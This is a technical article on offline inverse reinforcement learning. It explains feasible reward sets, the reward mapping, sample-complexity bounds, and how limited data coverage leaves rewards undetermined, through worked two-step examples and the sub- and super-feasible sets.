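# Feasible reward sets and data coverage in offline inverse reinforcement learning

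## Rewards, demonstrations and the feasible reward set

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard formulation in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They had two uses in mind, training a machine from demonstrations of a skill and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. The literature calls the demonstrator "the expert" because it assumes that the demonstrator acts as well as possible under the unknown reward.

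A learner that only needs to reproduce the expert's behaviour can copy it directly, which is called behavioural cloning. The usual argument for recovering a reward is that it can still be useful after the environment changes. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, using a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the central cell. An agent that runs into the obstacle bounces back with some probability and otherwise passes through. The expert acted in a grid where that probability was 0.8, and the learner then had to act in grids where it was 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Copying the behaviour worked reasonably well when the grid stayed the same but got worse as the new grid differed more from the old one, while a policy trained afresh on the recovered reward did well in every grid. The test favoured reward recovery because all its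 rewards depended only on the agent's position. In general, two rewards can fit the expert equally well in the old environment and call for different behaviour in the new one. The paper's theory avoids this problem by assuming that every reward that fits in the old environment also fits in the new one.

Inverse reinforcement learning faces two difficulties. The first is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The second arises when the learner (the person or program inferring the reward) has only a fixed record of past behaviour, which doesn't show where untried actions would have led. Much of the theory assumes the learner can run experiments and question the expert, but Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *Offline Inverse RL* that most applications don't allow this. Since 2021, a line of theoretical work has addressed the first difficulty by estimating the whole set of rewards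 that fit the behaviour, known as the feasible reward set. How much of that set the learner can determine from a fixed record depends on what the record covers.

### A decision process with the reward missing

The setting is a Markov decision process without its reward. It has a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, and a horizon $H$, which is the number of time steps in each run. The transition probability $p_h(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ at time step $h$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state, action and time step. For simplicity, every run starts in the same state.

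A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The visitation distribution $d^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, which depends on both the policy and the transition probabilities. The policy's support is the set of triples $(s,a,h)$ for which $d^{\pi}_h(s,a) > 0$.

In a small example with a horizon of two steps, the agent begins in a start state and moves to either $s_1$ or $s_2$ for the second step. It chooses action $a_1$ or $a_2$ at each step, and the run ends after the second action. From the start, $a_1$ always leads to $s_1$, while $a_2$ leads to $s_2$ with probability $q$ and otherwise to $s_1$. The expert always plays $a_1$, so its support contains only two state-action pairs, $a_1$ at the start and $a_1$ in $s_1$. An agent that chose uniformly at random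 at each step would reach $s_2$ with probability $q/2$, so its support would contain every state-action pair if $q > 0$.

Adding a reward function $r_h(s,a)$, usually limited to values between −1 and 1, turns this into an ordinary decision problem. Three functions describe how a policy fares in it. The value $V^{\pi}_h(s)$ is the expected sum of rewards from step $h$ to the end, for an agent in state $s$ that follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}_h(s,a)$ is the same sum for an agent that takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The two obey a recursion that starts from $V^{\pi}_{H+1}=0$ and runs backwards in time:

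$$Q^{\pi}_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}_{h+1}(s')\right], \qquad V^{\pi}_h(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}_h(s,a),$$

where the expectation is over the next state $s'$. The advantage, $A^{\pi}_h(s,a) = Q^{\pi}_h(s,a) - V^{\pi}_h(s)$, measures what the agent gains by departing from $\pi$ for one step to take action $a$. If no such departure gains anything in any state at any step, the policy is optimal.

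### One expert, many rewards

The goal of inverse reinforcement learning is to find a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always works, because every policy then collects zero and none beats the expert's. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give this as the reason why finding a single feasible reward is a trivial goal. Any constant reward works equally well. So does the reward that Lazzati and colleagues mention in a footnote, which assigns 0 to whatever the expert does and −1 to everything else, and so only restates the expert's policy as numbers. Multiplying any feasible reward by a positive constant also gives a feasible reward.

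Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, and they expressed this as a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. Over the following two decades, other authors proposed matching the features of the expert's behaviour, maximising a margin, or maximising the entropy of the predicted behaviour. Each rule selects one reward, but the analyst chooses the rule. Two analysts who apply different rules to the same data can therefore report different goals for the same person, and even unlimited data of the same kind may not resolve the disagreement.

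### What an offline dataset contains

The data are a set of trajectories, each listing the states an agent passed through and the actions it took, from the first step to the last, without rewards. Lazzati and colleagues assume that the learner has two such datasets, one from the expert and one from a behaviour policy, which may be more varied and may include actions the expert would never take. They require that in every state the expert reaches, the behaviour policy sometimes takes the expert's action, which is trivially true when the two policies are the same.

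Zhao and colleagues use a slightly different format, in which the learner has one dataset generated by the behaviour policy and the expert labels each step. In one version, the label is the action the expert would have taken there. In the other, it records whether the expert would ever take the action that the behaviour policy took. When the behaviour policy is the expert's own, the trajectories already contain the expert's actions, so the labels add nothing. For the first version, their general result also assumes that any action the expert ever takes has at least some minimum probability. Without this assumption, an action the expert takes once in a million cases would look like one the expert never takes unless the dataset was enormous.

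Both formats are offline because the learner can't rerun the environment, ask the expert about a new state, or request more data from a thinly covered region. In the two-step environment, every expert trajectory is start, $a_1$, $s_1$, $a_1$. A million of them contain no more information about this expert than one does, and a learner who has only these may know nothing about $q$.

### The feasible reward set

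The alternative to picking one reward is to describe all of them. In its first form, the feasible reward set contains every reward function, within the chosen limits, under which the expert's policy is optimal in every state at every time step:

$$\mathcal{R} = \left\{\, r : \; A^{\pi^E}_h(s,a;r) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } s,\ a \text{ and } h \,\right\},$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and the advantage is the one computed under $r$.

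Requiring optimality "in every state" is a strong condition because it covers states that the expert never visits, and even ones that no policy could reach. Zhao and colleagues note that it is stricter than the standard definition of an optimal policy, though it is common in this literature. In the two-step environment, for example, it excludes the reward that gives 1 for $a_1$ and −1 for $a_2$ at the start, 0 for both actions in $s_1$, and 0 for $a_1$ and 1 for $a_2$ in $s_2$. From the start, the expert collects a total of 1 and an agent that opens with $a_2$ collects at most 0, so no policy does better than the expert. The reward is still outside the set, because the expert's policy prescribes $a_1$ in $s_2$, where $a_2$ would earn more. The definition suits a learner who can put the expert in any state and watch, but it suits a fixed dataset much less well, so Lazzati and colleagues later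 replaced it.

The definition is useful because it leads to an explicit formula. The derivation starts from two conditions due to Ng and Russell. A reward is feasible exactly when the expert's advantage is zero for every action the expert plays and zero or negative for every other action. The first condition holds whenever no action has a positive advantage, because the value of a state is the average of the Q-values of the actions the expert plays there, and if none of them exceeds the average, they must all equal it.

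These conditions test a reward that somebody proposes. Metelli and colleagues, in 2021, turned them into a recipe for producing one, and Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, carried the recipe over to problems with a finite horizon. Choose any function $V_h(s)$, with $V_{H+1}=0$, and any function $A_h(s,a)$ that is never negative. Then set

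$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_{h+1}(s')\right] - A_h(s,a)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{a \text{ is not an expert action in } s \text{ at step } h\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues call this formula the reward mapping because it maps each choice of $V$ and $A$ to a reward. Leaving aside limits on size, the rewards it produces are exactly the feasible ones.

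Both halves of that claim follow from the recursion. If a reward is feasible, rearranging the recursion gives $r_h(s,a) = V^{\pi^E}_h(s) + A^{\pi^E}_h(s,a) - \mathbb{E}[V^{\pi^E}_{h+1}(s')]$. The advantage $A^{\pi^E}_h(s,a)$ is zero for expert actions and at most zero for the rest, so writing it as $-A_h(s,a)$ gives the formula. Conversely, suppose the reward is built from any $V$ and $A$ that the claim allows. At the last step, an expert action has reward exactly $V_H(s)$, and any other action has a reward lower by $A_H(s,a)$. So $V_H$ is the expert's value function at that step, and no other action does better. The same argument then applies to each earlier step in turn, back to the first.

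$V_h(s)$ is the value of the state to the expert. Subtracting the expected value of the next state leaves the reward that the current step must provide for the values to be consistent. $A_h(s,a)$ is the loss from taking a non-expert action once and then following the expert's policy; it is the advantage with its sign reversed. The expert's policy enters only through the indicator, so it matters which actions the expert takes but not how often. If the expert chooses randomly between two actions, even with very unequal probabilities, both must be equally good, because taking a worse action would be a mistake.

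Adding up the rewards along a run shows what the two functions do. In the sum of $V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')]$ over all steps, each term cancels against the next, and only the worth of the start state is left. So for any policy $\pi$,

$$\text{expected total reward of } \pi \;=\; V_1(\text{start}) \;-\; \sum_{h}\ \sum_{\substack{(s,a):\ a \text{ not an}\\ \text{expert action}}} d^{\pi}_h(s,a)\, A_h(s,a).$$

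The function $V$ contributes the same amount to every policy's total reward. It moves reward between steps and states without changing which policy is best, an effect known as reward shaping. Only $A$ separates good policies from bad ones, and the expert's behaviour reveals only the sign of $A$. Metelli and colleagues noted in 2021 that someone who watches an expert choose an action can infer that the action is optimal, but not how much worse the others were.

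A stronger assumption about the expert can help determine $A$ but still leave $V$ undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers a softly optimal expert, who chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. If the transition probabilities are known, this expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a shaping term that depends on a function of the state.

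If each reward lies between −1 and 1, then $|V_h(s)|$ is at most the number of steps remaining, and $|A_h(s,a)|$ is at most twice that number. Some choices of $V$ and $A$ within these limits still give rewards outside that range. Zhao and colleagues allow this, so their mapping can produce feasible rewards of size up to $3H$. This does not affect their purpose, because they estimate the mapping itself.

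### The two-step environment worked through

Let $q=1$, so that $a_2$ at the start always leads to $s_2$. Choose $V(\text{start})=1$, $V(s_1)=0$ and $V(s_2)=1$, with $A(\text{start},a_2)=0.5$ and $A=0$ at the second step. The formula then gives the rewards at the start:

$$r(\text{start},a_1) = 1 - 0 = 1, \qquad r(\text{start},a_2) = 1 - 1 - 0.5 = -0.5.$$

At the second step there is no future value to subtract, so the reward for both actions is 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$. Starting with $a_1$ gives a total reward of $1+0=1$, and starting with $a_2$ gives $-0.5+1=0.5$. The first action $a_1$ is therefore better by 0.5, which is the value chosen for $A(\text{start},a_2)$. The actions tie at the second step, so $a_1$ is also optimal there.

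Other choices of $V$ and $A$ fit the same expert. The table below compares this reward with four others, all with $q=1$. Unless otherwise noted, both actions give the same reward at the second step, and the totals are for an agent that plays $a_1$ there.

| Reward | $a_1$ at start | $a_2$ at start | In $s_1$ | In $s_2$ | Total, opening with $a_1$ | Total, opening with $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
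| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty for any non-expert action | 0 | −1 | 0 ($a_2$: −1) | 0 ($a_2$: −1) | 0 | −1 |
| The worked example | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pleasant action, bad destination | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Experts with the rewards in the last two rows produce identical trajectories, but they avoid $s_2$ for different reasons. The expert with the worked reward likes being in $s_2$ but finds the way there unpleasant. The expert with the bottom reward enjoys taking $a_2$ but dislikes where it leads. Suppose a new action led from the start to $s_2$ and gave the same reward as $a_1$. The first expert would take it, because its total would rise from 1 to 2. The second would not, because its total would fall from 0 to −1.

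Knowing the expert's policy constrains the reward only weakly. The example has six rewards, two at the start and two in each later state. The formula expresses them in terms of six numbers: three values of $V$ and three of $A$, one for each non-expert action. Knowing the policy exactly therefore removes no unknowns and only requires the three values of $A$ to be nonnegative. If we drew all six rewards independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, the expert's policy would be optimal in every state in one draw out of eight. In larger problems with a deterministic expert, the feasible set likewise has as many dimensions as the space of all rewards. The number of unknowns falls only when the expert plays several actions in the same state, because those actions must have equal value.

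### From choosing a reward to estimating the set

For twenty years after Ng and Russell, most work went into rules for choosing one reward. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues studied the whole set of feasible rewards instead. They wanted to know how errors in the estimated transition probabilities and the estimated expert policy affect the reward, and the answer for a single reward would have depended on the rule used to choose it. They showed that for every feasible reward of the true problem, the estimated problem has a feasible reward that differs from it by at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from mistaking a non-expert action for an expert action. The second is the error in the expected value of the next state, $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, caused by errors in the transition probabilities.

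They then bounded how much data a learner needs, which they describe as the first sample-complexity result for inverse reinforcement learning. Their learner had a simulator that let it choose any state and action, receive a random next state, and see what the expert would do. Spreading the queries evenly over the state-action pairs was enough, with a total number of queries proportional to the number of pairs and to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. The guarantee covered a pair of reference rewards fixed in advance, one from the true set and one from the estimated set, but did not cover all rewards at once with the same dataset. Lindner and colleagues removed the simulator and let the learner explore by running whole trajectories, but their guarantee was also limited to rewards fixed in advance.

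Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked for accuracy across the entire set. They measured the distance between two sets of rewards with the Hausdorff metric: for each reward in one set, find the nearest reward in the other, note the gap, and take the worst gap in either direction. The gap between two single rewards was the largest difference at any state, action and time step. Under this measure, if an algorithm is to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true set with probability at least $1-\delta$, there are problems on which it needs, on average, at least on the order of

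$$\frac{H^3\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + |\mathcal{S}|\right)$$

queries to the simulator, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. (These are single queries. Results for offline data count trajectories.) Halving the allowed error multiplies the requirement by four, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight, or by four if the transition probabilities are the same at every step. No cleverer algorithm can escape this, and none is needed, because querying every state-action pair equally often meets the bound up to logarithmic factors.

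The proof constructs problems that are hard to tell apart. In one family, every action leads to a good or a bad final state with equal probability, except for one action that makes the good state slightly more likely. The learner has to find that action because the reward must offset its advantage to keep the expert's choice optimal. In the other family, each action can lead to many next states, with each state's probability shifted slightly up or down, and the number of possible patterns is exponential in the number of states. This gives the extra $|\mathcal{S}|$ in the bracket. A learner that targets one reward needs only the average of one function $V$ over the next states, but a learner that targets the whole set needs accurate averages for every $V$, including one that puts all its weight on the errors in the estimate.

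The same paper shows that small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in the full feasible set, but that this can fail when the set is restricted to convenient kinds of reward. For example, many practical algorithms use rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose $a_2$ leads to $s_+$ or $s_-$ with equal probability, and the expert prefers $a_1$, which leads to $s_+$ slightly more than half the time. Then $s_+$ must be worth at least as much as $s_-$. A learner that estimates the probability of reaching $s_+$ from $a_1$ as slightly below half concludes the reverse, however small the error. If the reward can also depend on the action, a small adjustment to it compensates for the error. Metelli and colleagues found similar failures for rewards that stay the same over time, and for rewards that must keep the expert's actions ahead by a fixed margin.

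Later work has extended the set-based approach beyond a single perfect expert. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far from optimal it may be, and keep only the rewards under which all of them stay within their limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The constant reward always remains, because every demonstrator is optimal under it, so excluding it requires a further rule.

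A simulator also removes the second of the subject's two difficulties. In the two-step environment, a learner with a simulator can estimate $q$ as accurately as it likes by repeatedly trying $a_2$ at the start and counting how often $s_2$ follows. Metelli and colleagues noted in 2023 that their guarantee would not carry over to a learner that could only run trajectories, because some states may be almost impossible to reach and the learner then couldn't control the largest error over all states. A learner with a finished record can't even choose the trajectories, so if $a_2$ never occurs in the record, it has no observations from which to estimate $q$.

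## What visited state-action pairs determine and what they leave open

A fixed dataset does not determine the reward for the state-action pairs it contains, but it can restrict the reward for pairs it does not contain. In the two-step environment, the expert takes $a_1$ at the start in every run, yet a feasible reward can assign this action any value from −1 to 1. The expert never starts with $a_2$ in the data, but the data still rule out some rewards for it. If $a_2$ had a reward of 1 at the start and everything else had a reward of 0, the expert would have started with $a_2$.

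Each visit to a state-action pair adds one observation of where the action leads. If the trajectory comes from the expert, or the expert has labelled it, the visit also shows what the expert does in that state. With unlimited data, the learner knows the transition probabilities for every pair in the behaviour policy's support, and the expert's action in every state the expert reaches. These facts restrict the reward only through the assumption that the expert acts optimally.

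The reward mapping, which builds a feasible reward from $V$ and $A$, works differently for visited and unvisited pairs. For a visited pair, the learner can compute the reward that goes with any choice of $V$ and $A$. For an unvisited pair it can't, because the formula includes the expected value of the next state. Take the numbers from the worked example, $V(\text{start})=1$, $V(s_1)=0$, $V(s_2)=1$ and $A(\text{start},a_2)=0.5$, but suppose the learner doesn't know $q$, the probability that $a_2$ leads to $s_2$. The reward for $a_2$ at the start is then

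$$r(\text{start},a_2) = 1 - q - 0.5 = 0.5 - q,$$

which is −0.5 if $a_2$ always leads to $s_2$ and 0.5 if it never does. The reward for $a_1$ is 1 in both cases. So a learner could know how much the expert values each state, and how costly a mistake $a_2$ would be, and still not know whether the expert finds $a_2$ itself pleasant or unpleasant.

Even data that covered every state-action pair would not fully determine the reward. A softly optimal expert sometimes takes every action, but its behavior determines the reward only up to shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* traces this result to econometric work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results from finite problems to much more general state and action spaces. In these spaces, the reward can also change arbitrarily on any set of pairs that the expert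 visits with probability zero.

Observing the agent in a second environment can rule out rewards that data from a single environment can't, because rewards that fit equally well in one environment may not do so in the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant.

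### A constraint on the reward and the environment together

Four numbers are enough to describe the choice at the start of the two-step environment. Let $x$ and $y$ be the rewards for $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the start, and let $u$ and $v$ be the best rewards available at the second step in $s_1$ and $s_2$. An agent that opens with $a_1$ and then acts well collects $x+u$. An agent that opens with $a_2$ and then acts well collects $y+(1-q)u+qv$ on average. Opening with $a_1$ is therefore optimal exactly when

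$$x - y \;\ge\; q\,(v-u).$$

The left side is the immediate advantage of $a_1$. The right side is the later advantage of $a_2$, which is the chance of ending up in $s_2$ instead of $s_1$ multiplied by how much better $s_2$ is. The expert's choice shows that the inequality holds but doesn't reveal any of the five numbers in it.

If the learner knew the reward, it could use the same inequality to learn about $q$, provided that the expert knows $q$. For example, with the reward from the earlier table in which $a_2$ is pleasant but leads somewhere bad ($x=0$, $y=0.75$, $u=0$ and $v=-1$), the inequality becomes $-0.75 \ge -q$. If an expert with this reward refuses $a_2$, then $a_2$ must lead to $s_2$ at least three quarters of the time. Econometricians make inferences of this kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of players choosing where to serve.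 The analyst can reasonably treat the reward as known and recover the player's beliefs about how each serve direction affects the score. When both the reward and the transition probabilities are unknown, behaviour constrains only which combinations of the two are possible.

### Optimality from the start state

The first definition of the feasible set asks the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, which a learner with a fixed dataset can't check where the expert never goes. The replacement that Lazzati and colleagues proposed in 2024 asks only for the best possible total from the start:

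$$\mathcal{R} = \left\{\, r : \; V^{\pi^E}_1(\text{start};r) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_1(\text{start};r) \,\right\}.$$

They assume a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The new set contains every reward in the older set, and the two sets are equal when the expert reaches every state at every step.

The new set constrains the expert's actions only in states that the expert reaches. The proof uses a standard identity, the performance difference lemma. Write $V^*_h(s)$ for the value of a state to an agent that acts optimally from then on, and $Q^*_h(s,a)$ for the value of taking $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. The expert's loss, which is the gap between the best possible total and the expert's own, is

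$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_1(\text{start}) - V^{\pi^E}_1(\text{start}) \;=\; \sum_h \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi^E}_h(s,a)\,\bigl[\,V^*_h(s) - Q^*_h(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

The bracket is the value lost by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, so it is never negative. The weighted sum is therefore zero only if the bracket is zero at every state-action pair the expert visits. States the expert never enters have weight zero, so the expert's policy in those states does not affect the sum.

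Under the older definition, one reward was infeasible because it was higher for $a_2$ than for $a_1$ in $s_2$, where the expert's policy prescribes $a_1$. The new set includes that reward because the expert never reaches $s_2$. In general, the new set is the union of the older feasible sets of all policies that match the expert's actions in the states the expert visits. In the two-step environment, it therefore includes the rewards that are feasible for an expert who would play $a_1$ in $s_2$ and those that are feasible for an expert who would play $a_2$ there.

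Rewards in unvisited states still matter because they affect how much an agent could gain by going there. That gain depends on the best the agent could do in those states, not just on what the expert's policy would do. Suppose $q=1$ and every reward is 0, except that $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 in $s_2$. An agent that leaves the expert's path by taking $a_2$ first and then follows the expert's policy in $s_2$ gets a total of 0, the same as the expert. But an agent that takes $a_2$ both times gets 1, so the expert is not optimal. For this reason, Lazzati and colleagues compare the expert's action with each alternative under every policy that copies the expert in the states the expert visits, whatever that policy does elsewhere.

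They also work out what would happen if a learner with partial coverage kept the older definition. Suppose the behaviour policy misses at least one state at every step. The data then don't show what the expert would do in that state or where any action there leads. A reward is certain to satisfy the older definition only if every action in that state is optimal, wherever the actions lead. If two states at the next step had different values, one action might lead to the better state and another to the worse, and the two actions could not both be optimal. So from the second step on, all states at the same step must have equal value. The expert's action must then give the same reward in every state the expert reaches at that step, and no other action there can give a higher one. These rewards are nearly constant and don't depend on any of the transition probabilities the learner has estimated.

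The start-state definition avoids this collapse because the learner needs to know the expert's actions only in states where it has observed them. It still needs to know where the other actions lead.

### Identical data from different environments

Suppose the expert's policy and the behaviour policy both play $a_1$ everywhere. The environments with $q=0$ and $q=1$ then produce the same trajectories, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Consider a reward of 1 for either action at the start, 1 in $s_2$ and 0 in $s_1$. If $q=0$, both first actions lead to $s_1$, so every policy collects 1 and the expert's loss is 0. If $q=1$, a policy that starts with $a_2$ collects 2 while the expert collects 1, so the expert's loss is 1.

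*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses this example to prove that no algorithm can reliably estimate the expert's loss from offline data. Any estimate an algorithm reports for this reward is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two environments. The example also shows that the start-state feasible set depends on $q$, because it contains this reward when $q=0$ but not when $q=1$.

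With rewards restricted to between −1 and 1, the two feasible sets are at least 1 apart in the Hausdorff metric that Metelli and colleagues used in 2023. This follows from the reward function that assigns −1 to $a_1$ and 1 to $a_2$ at the start, then 1 to $s_1$ and −1 to $s_2$. When $q=1$, both initial actions give a total of 0, so the expert is optimal. When $q=0$, both lead to $s_1$, so a feasible reward function must assign at least as much to $a_1$ as to $a_2$ at the start. The nearest one raises the reward for $a_1$ by 1 and lowers the reward for $a_2$ by 1. Because the sets are at least 1 apart, any single estimate must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

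Randomising doesn't help the algorithm, because the data have the same distribution in both environments and so its output does too. No output can be less than 0.5 away from both correct sets, so the probabilities of being that close to each add up to at most one. The algorithm must therefore miss by 0.5 or more at least half the time in one of the two environments, however many trajectories it has.

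Lazzati and colleagues (2024) prove this in general. Even when the learner knows the expert's complete policy, including its actions in states the expert never reaches, the start-state set is not learnable if some policy could reach a state that the behaviour policy never visits. The learner lacks knowledge of the environment, and asking the expert more about its own choices would not provide it.

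Some gaps in the data are harmless. If no policy can reach a state, its reward doesn't affect any policy's total reward, so the learner can leave it arbitrary and still recover the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of a state that is missing only at the first step, because runs never begin there. An untried action at the last step, such as $a_2$ in $s_1$, which the expert never plays, is also harmless because the run ends there anyway. If the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action in every state it reaches, it reaches every state that any policy could, and unlimited data then determine the feasible set completely. In most other cases, an untried action before the last step leaves part of the set undetermined, because the learner can't rule out any next state.

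### Surely feasible and possibly feasible rewards

A learner that can't recover the feasible set can still ask which rewards are in it for certain and which might be. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all transition models that agree with the true one on the behaviour policy's support. These are the environments that unlimited data can't rule out. Write $\mathcal{R}(p')$ for the start-state feasible set in environment $p'$. Lazzati and colleagues define the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets as

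$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap} = \bigcap_{p' \in \mathcal{P}} \mathcal{R}(p'), \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup} = \bigcup_{p' \in \mathcal{P}} \mathcal{R}(p').$$

A reward is in the sub-feasible set if the expert is optimal under it in every environment in $\mathcal{P}$, and in the super-feasible set if the expert is optimal in at least one. The true environment belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, so the true feasible set lies between the two. When the behaviour policy visits every state-action pair, $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the true environment and all three sets are equal.

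In the two-step environment with only the expert's data, suppose the learner knows that $a_2$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$ but not how often. Then $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A surely feasible reward must satisfy $x-y \ge q(v-u)$ for all of these values. The right side is a straight line in $q$, so its largest value is at one of the ends, and the condition becomes

$$x-y \;\ge\; \max(0,\; v-u) \qquad \text{for the sub-feasible set.}$$

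A possibly feasible reward needs only one value of $q$ that works, so the smaller end counts:

$$x-y \;\ge\; \min(0,\; v-u) \qquad \text{for the super-feasible set.}$$

Both sets also require $a_1$ to be the best action in $s_1$, because the expert visits $s_1$ and takes $a_1$ there. They constrain the actions in $s_2$ only through the value of the best one.

The table below applies these conditions to some of the earlier rewards and two others. The fourth column gives the values of $q$ for which the expert is optimal.

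| Reward | $x-y$ | $v-u$ | Feasible if | Status without knowing $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | any $q$ | surely feasible |
| Penalty for any non-expert action | 1 | 0 | any $q$ | surely feasible |
| The worked example | 1.5 | 1 | any $q$ | surely feasible |
| Pleasant action, bad destination | −0.75 | −1 | $q \ge 0.75$ | possibly feasible |
| 1 at the start and in $s_2$, 0 in $s_1$ | 0 | 1 | $q = 0$ | possibly feasible |
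| 1 for $a_2$ at the start, 0 otherwise | −1 | 0 | no $q$ | ruled out |

The gap between the two conditions is $|v-u|$, the difference in value between the possible destinations. The learner's ignorance of $q$ has no effect if $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equally good, but affects many rewards if their values differ greatly. Partial knowledge of $q$ narrows the gap proportionally, so a learner that could confine $q$ to an interval of width 0.2 would face a gap of $0.2\,|v-u|$. More trajectories from the same expert would not narrow the gap.

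Suppose the two actions have the same reward at the second step, and $x$, $y$, $u$ and $v$ are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The expert's data alone then determine the status of three quarters of the rewards, with three eighths surely feasible and three eighths ruled out. The remaining quarter depends on $q$. Once $q$ is known, exactly half of all the rewards are feasible, whatever its value. The three-quarters figure would change with the environment and with how the rewards are drawn.

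Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learnable sets can bound the feasible set more tightly than the sub- and super-feasible sets. A larger inner set would include some reward outside the sub-feasible set, and by definition that reward is not feasible in some environment in $\mathcal{P}$. Data from that environment have the same distribution as data from the true one, so a method that learns the larger set would include the reward there too, breaking its guarantee that the set contains only feasible rewards. Similarly, a smaller outer set would leave out some reward that is feasible in an environment the learner can't rule out. The sub- and super-feasible sets are learnable because they depend only on the expert's actions in the states the expert visits and on transition probabilities within the behaviour policy's support, both of which the learner can estimate from finitely many trajectories.

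"Tightest" here means tightest for a learner that has only the data. The general definition lets an untried action lead to any state, even one that anyone familiar with the environment would rule out. The example above assumed more by limiting $a_2$ to two destinations. If $a_2$ could also leave the agent in the start state for the second step, with $w$ as the best reward there, the sub-feasible condition would become $x-y \ge \max(0, v-u, w-u)$. Each additional possible destination can only shrink the sub-feasible set and enlarge the super-feasible one. Knowing that an action can't lead to certain states can therefore tighten both sets, even without exact probabilities.

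### Data from the expert alone

Many datasets contain only the expert's trajectories. If the expert is deterministic, such data include no alternatives to its actions. Under the heading "A Bitter Lesson", Lazzati and colleagues show that in this case, in every state the expert reaches, a surely feasible reward is at least as high for the expert's action at that step as for any other action.

To prove it, take a state $s$ that the expert reaches at step $h$, the expert's action $a^E$ there, and some other action $a$. For the expert to be optimal in an environment $p'$, the reward must satisfy

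$$r_h(s,a) \;\le\; r_h(s,a^E) + \mathbb{E}_{a^E}\!\left[V^*_{h+1}(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a}\!\left[V^*_{h+1}(s')\right],$$

where the two expectations are over the next state after $a^E$ and after $a$. The learner has never seen $a$ in this state at this step. One of the environments it can't rule out is therefore the one where $a$ leads to exactly the same places as $a^E$, with the same probabilities. In that environment the two expectations cancel, leaving $r_h(s,a) \le r_h(s,a^E)$. A surely feasible reward has to pass the test in every environment in $\mathcal{P}$, including this one, which proves the result.

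The proof by Lazzati and colleagues uses an environment in which $a$ leads straight to the most valuable state at the next step. Under the resulting stronger condition, the reward for the expert's action must exceed the reward for $a$ by at least the difference between the highest next-step value and the average next-step value after the expert's action. In the two-step environment, that difference is $\max(u,v)-u$, which equals the $\max(0, v-u)$ found above. Giving the expert's action the highest reward is therefore necessary but not always enough. For example, the reward function that equals 1 at the start and in $s_2$ gives both opening actions the same reward, but it is not surely feasible, because $a_2$ might lead to $s_2$.

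The sub-feasible set always contains at least one reward, even for a learner that has no information about the alternatives to the expert's actions. In the states the expert reaches, this reward gives 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other action, and it gives 0 for everything in the remaining states. The expert collects 0, and no policy can collect more than 0 in any environment, so the expert is optimal wherever the untried actions lead. But this is the penalty reward again, which only restates what the expert did.

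The result brings inverse reinforcement learning close to copying behaviour. Unlike a plain record of actions, a reward can explain an action by its consequences, as when the expert accepts less reward now to get more later. With expert-only data, no surely feasible reward needs this kind of explanation. At every step on the expert's path, the expert's action has the highest immediate reward, so an agent that maximised only immediate reward would act as the expert did, apart from ties. This is because the learner lacks evidence about alternative actions, whether or not the expert was looking ahead.

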